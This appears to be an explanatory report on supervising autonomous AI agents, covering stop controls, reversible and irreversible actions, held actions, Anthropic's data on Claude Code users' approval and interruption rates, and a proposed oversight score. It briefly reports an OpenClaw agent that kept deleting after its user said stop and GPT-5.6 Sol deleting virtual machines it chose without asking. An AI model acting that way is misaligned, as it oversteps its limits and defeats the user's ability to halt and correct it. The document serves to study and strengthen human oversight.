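According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users can pause a Dot at any time and redirect it as it works. The effect of a pause depends on how far the work has progressed.

Suppose an agent is moving a hotel booking to a cheaper hotel. It finds a room, cancels the old booking, reserves the new one and emails the user's travelling companion. If the user stops it during the search, nothing has changed, but if they stop it just after the cancellation, they have no room. If the new hotel has already received the request, the booking stands even after the agent stops. A safer agent would reserve the new room before cancelling the old one, so that the user has a room whenever they stop it.

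Stopping the model prevents it from choosing another action, but other things may continue:

- programs that the agent has already started
- other agents working for it
- scheduled tasks and the next time it has set itself to wake
- sessions on websites where it has signed in

The sessions matter most when the user suspects that an attacker is directing the agent. A Dot stays signed in after a task, so the user has to pause it, clear the cookies and disconnect its apps to shut it out.

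Shutting down Muse's virtual machine would end every program on it but would not recall an email already sent. It is unclear whether users can shut down the machine themselves, or what happens to a task in progress when they try to stop Muse. A permission that expires at midnight is more dependable than a manual stop for a user who will be asleep by then.

The stop control also has to work even when the model doesn't follow instructions. The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting after its user told it to stop had received only another instruction, which the model could fail to follow. Users can test their own stop button by giving the agent a harmless job, such as creating ten calendar entries one at a time, and pausing it after the third. If only a fourth appears, the agent probably finished a step already under way, but if all ten appear, the button is of little use in an emergency.

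### What can be reversed

| Action | What the user may get back | What they can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a file | The earlier version, if a copy exists where the agent can't reach it | Work done since that copy |
| Changing a calendar event | The original event | Time that other people spent rearranging their plans |
| Buying something | The money, if the seller accepts a cancellation or return | Fees, postage and time |
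| Transferring money | The money, if the recipient or the bank cooperates | The money, if neither does |
| Sending an email | Nothing after delivery, though a correction can follow | The recipient's first impression |
| Disclosing private information | Nothing | The secret |

Whether the user can reverse an action may depend on when they find out about it. A hotel booking with free cancellation until 6 p.m. is easy to undo that morning but expensive to undo the next day. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer. An activity record could do so by marking each entry "can undo", "can undo until 6 p.m." or "cannot undo", and listing entries with the closest deadlines first.

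Wu and colleagues propose "Agent Insurance" for losses that remain. A service could hold its fee in escrow until the agent had verifiably delivered, agent providers could post collateral, and users could buy cover for specified failures, such as an agent carrying out a task wrongly. The insurer would also need the activity record as evidence of what the agent did. Wu and colleagues accept that compensation can't reverse some harms. For example, it can't undo the disclosure of a user's diagnosis to an employer.

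### Holding an action until somebody can cancel it

Delaying an irreversible action is often easier than repairing its effects. With delayed execution, the agent fully prepares an email or order, but software holds it until a set time. Some email services already do this with an "undo send" button, which works because the service waits a few seconds before sending anything.

A countdown of a few seconds, or even an hour, doesn't help someone who is asleep. It would work better if it started when the user opened the morning summary. If they never opened it, the software could drop the less important items and hold the others for a decision, so that silence never counted as permission.

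Information can go out of date during the delay. A reply written at 2 a.m. may confirm a dinner that the other person cancels at 6 a.m., and the price of a flight may rise. The agent should check the facts again just before the software releases the action, and ask the user again if the terms have changed. Delay also doesn't protect information the agent has already disclosed. If the agent puts private information into a web search and then writes an email, holding the email doesn't undo the search.

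### How Claude Code users supervise as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on how people follow agents. It covers millions of interactions from two sources. For agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, the researchers could examine only individual actions, not the sequences they belonged to. For Claude Code, they could link requests and trace whole pieces of work, but Claude Code is only one product and is used mostly for programming.

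jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, gives the main figures:

| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code ran with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | More than 40% (750 sessions or more) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a message and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns grew much. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Most turns were so short that nearly all the data describes people who were waiting at a keyboard or had only just left it.

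Claude also stopped on its own, and more often as tasks became more complex. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude paused for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Unlike watching the agent, these check-ins don't require the user to notice anything, but they depend on the agent recognising that it is unsure. When GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find the virtual machines it was meant to delete, it chose others without asking.

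If an agent asks a question overnight, it may wait hours for an answer. In the meantime, it can work on something else, as long as it leaves alone whatever the question is about. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for more input.

### Better supervision, or less of it?

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets the figures favourably. Experienced users let the agent proceed, and they step in when something looks unusual. On this reading, they supervise better than before because they have learned which signs of trouble matter and no longer focus on routine commands. The poor catch rates for approval prompts make this plausible, since giving up the prompts may not reduce safety much.

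The less favourable reading is that these users watch less and intervene late. An approval prompt appears before an action, but a user interrupts an agent that is already working, so they may stop the next command after the previous one has run. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and that figure doesn't show how many of those turns they were following.

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns also leaves out refused permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for these prompts. At that rate, a new user who gets one prompt per turn would refuse 7% of them, and if they also interrupted 5% of turns, they would step in during up to 12% of turns. An experienced user who sees no prompts and interrupts 9% of turns could therefore step in less often. If the new user got fewer prompts per turn, the experienced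 user could be the one who steps in more, so the interruption rate alone doesn't show whether total supervision rose or fell.

The two groups of users may also be different kinds of people. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, shows that the auto-approval data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by February, a user had to average about five a day, including weekends. Such heavy users are probably more often professionals, and people who had bad experiences may have left long before their 750th session. Anthropic points out that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users who prefer more independence changing the settings as they learn what Claude can do.

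The data therefore don't show which reading is right. Researchers could test this by planting a known mistake in a long task, randomly assigning both experienced and new users to work with or without approval prompts, and recording who stopped the agent and whether they did so before the mistake caused damage. Some participants would also need to be allowed to leave the room during the task, as users of always-on agents do.

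In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, a share between the February figures for new and experienced users. Now that auto mode is the default, many new users never make the choice that the February study measured.

### One night and 200 actions

Suppose a personal agent takes 200 actions between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. These numbers are invented, but several of the agent's tasks come from OpenAI's examples of what a Dot can do.

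| What the agent does | Actions | When the user hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads messages, searches the web and compares prices | 170 | Only if they open the record |
| Files receipts, writes drafts and adds provisional calendar entries | 18 | In one line of the morning summary |
| Prepares replies and small orders, which software holds | 7 | In the summary, with time to cancel |
| Reaches a decision that the user has to make | 4 | In the summary, as a question |
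| Finds that the airline has cancelled the user's 9.30 a.m. flight | 1 | At once |

The four questions concern a $300 refund on a television that has dropped in price, a cheaper internet plan, an apartment viewing and a work trip that clashes with a parent–teacher meeting. All are worth the user's attention, but waiting until morning would not make any of them noticeably worse.

The flight is different because waiting costs something and the user can act on the news. A simple test is to wake the user if

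p × L > W,

where p is the chance that waiting until morning causes a loss, L is the size of that loss and W is what the user would pay not to be woken. If there is a 40% chance that the last seats on another morning flight will sell out, and missing it would cost $300, waiting costs $120 on average. Someone who puts a night's sleep at $50 would want the call. For the internet bill, p is close to zero, so even a large saving can wait.

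If monitoring software detects a suspected attack or a serious mistake, such as the agent sending files to an unknown address at 3 a.m., it should pause the agent immediately instead of waiting for the user to decide. A mistaken pause loses a few hours of work. The user needs a call only if they can do something before morning, such as freezing a bank card.

At breakfast, the user has the seven held actions and the four questions to decide. At 33 seconds each, as with the clearest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, these 11 items take about six minutes. Checking all 200 actions at the same pace would take 110 minutes.

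The short summary is safe only if the software has sorted the actions correctly. The 170 reading steps could include a search query containing private information, and the user would probably never open that entry. The software could reduce this risk by also listing each time the agent opened an unfamiliar website after reading private data.

### Counting the user's effort as a cost

If the user could have done the whole night's work by hand in an hour, spending 110 minutes checking it makes no sense. The Agentic Oversight Index (AOI), the score that Wu and colleagues proposed in November 2026, counts such effort against the agent, with a weight of λ. In full, it is

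AOI = U − λP, where U = tanh((V − C) / s) and P = H / H₀.

V is the value of the result and C the cost of running the agent. Dividing by s, a typical value for that kind of task, puts different tasks on a common scale, and tanh maps the quotient to between −1 and 1. H is the user's effort, a weighted combination of the number of interventions, the time spent supervising, the difficulty of the decisions and the burden of being accountable. H₀ is the effort of doing the task without an agent, so a P of 1 means that supervising the agent takes as much effort as doing the task oneself.

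Suppose the night's work is worth $50 after running costs, s is also $50, λ is 0.5 and only time counts as effort. U is then tanh(1), or 0.76.

| How the user supervises | Time | P | AOI on a faultless night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all 200 actions | 110 minutes | 1.83 | −0.16 |
| Decides the 11 items in the summary | 6 minutes | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Checks nothing | 0 minutes | 0 | 0.76 |

On a night when the agent makes no mistakes, the user who checks nothing scores highest. If the agent has prepared a mistaken order that would waste $40, a user who reads the summary cancels it and still scores 0.71. For a user who checks nothing, the net value falls to $10 and the score to 0.20. Over many nights, reading the summary gives a higher average score than not checking if such mistakes occur on more than about one night in 11. With λ at 0.1, which gives less weight to the user's time, that threshold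 drops to one night in 56. How much supervision seems worthwhile therefore depends largely on λ, and users will disagree about what its value should be.

The index handles extra work and serious damage differently. Wu and colleagues set no lower limit on the score, so that an agent that creates enormous amounts of work for its user scores worse than one that is merely annoying. But U can never fall below −1. If an evaluator counts damage as negative value, then with s at $50, net losses of $500 and $50,000 both give a U of almost exactly −1. An agent that occasionally loses $50,000 could therefore score about the same as one that occasionally loses $500.

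The score also depends on someone noticing the damage. If the agent sends a client's confidential file to the wrong person and nobody finds out, an evaluator will record full value and very little effort. Counting only supervision time also understates the burden on the user, because a one-minute call at 2 a.m. is far more disruptive than one at breakfast. The evaluator can give interruptions their own weight in the formula, but the user would have to say how heavily to count lost sleep.
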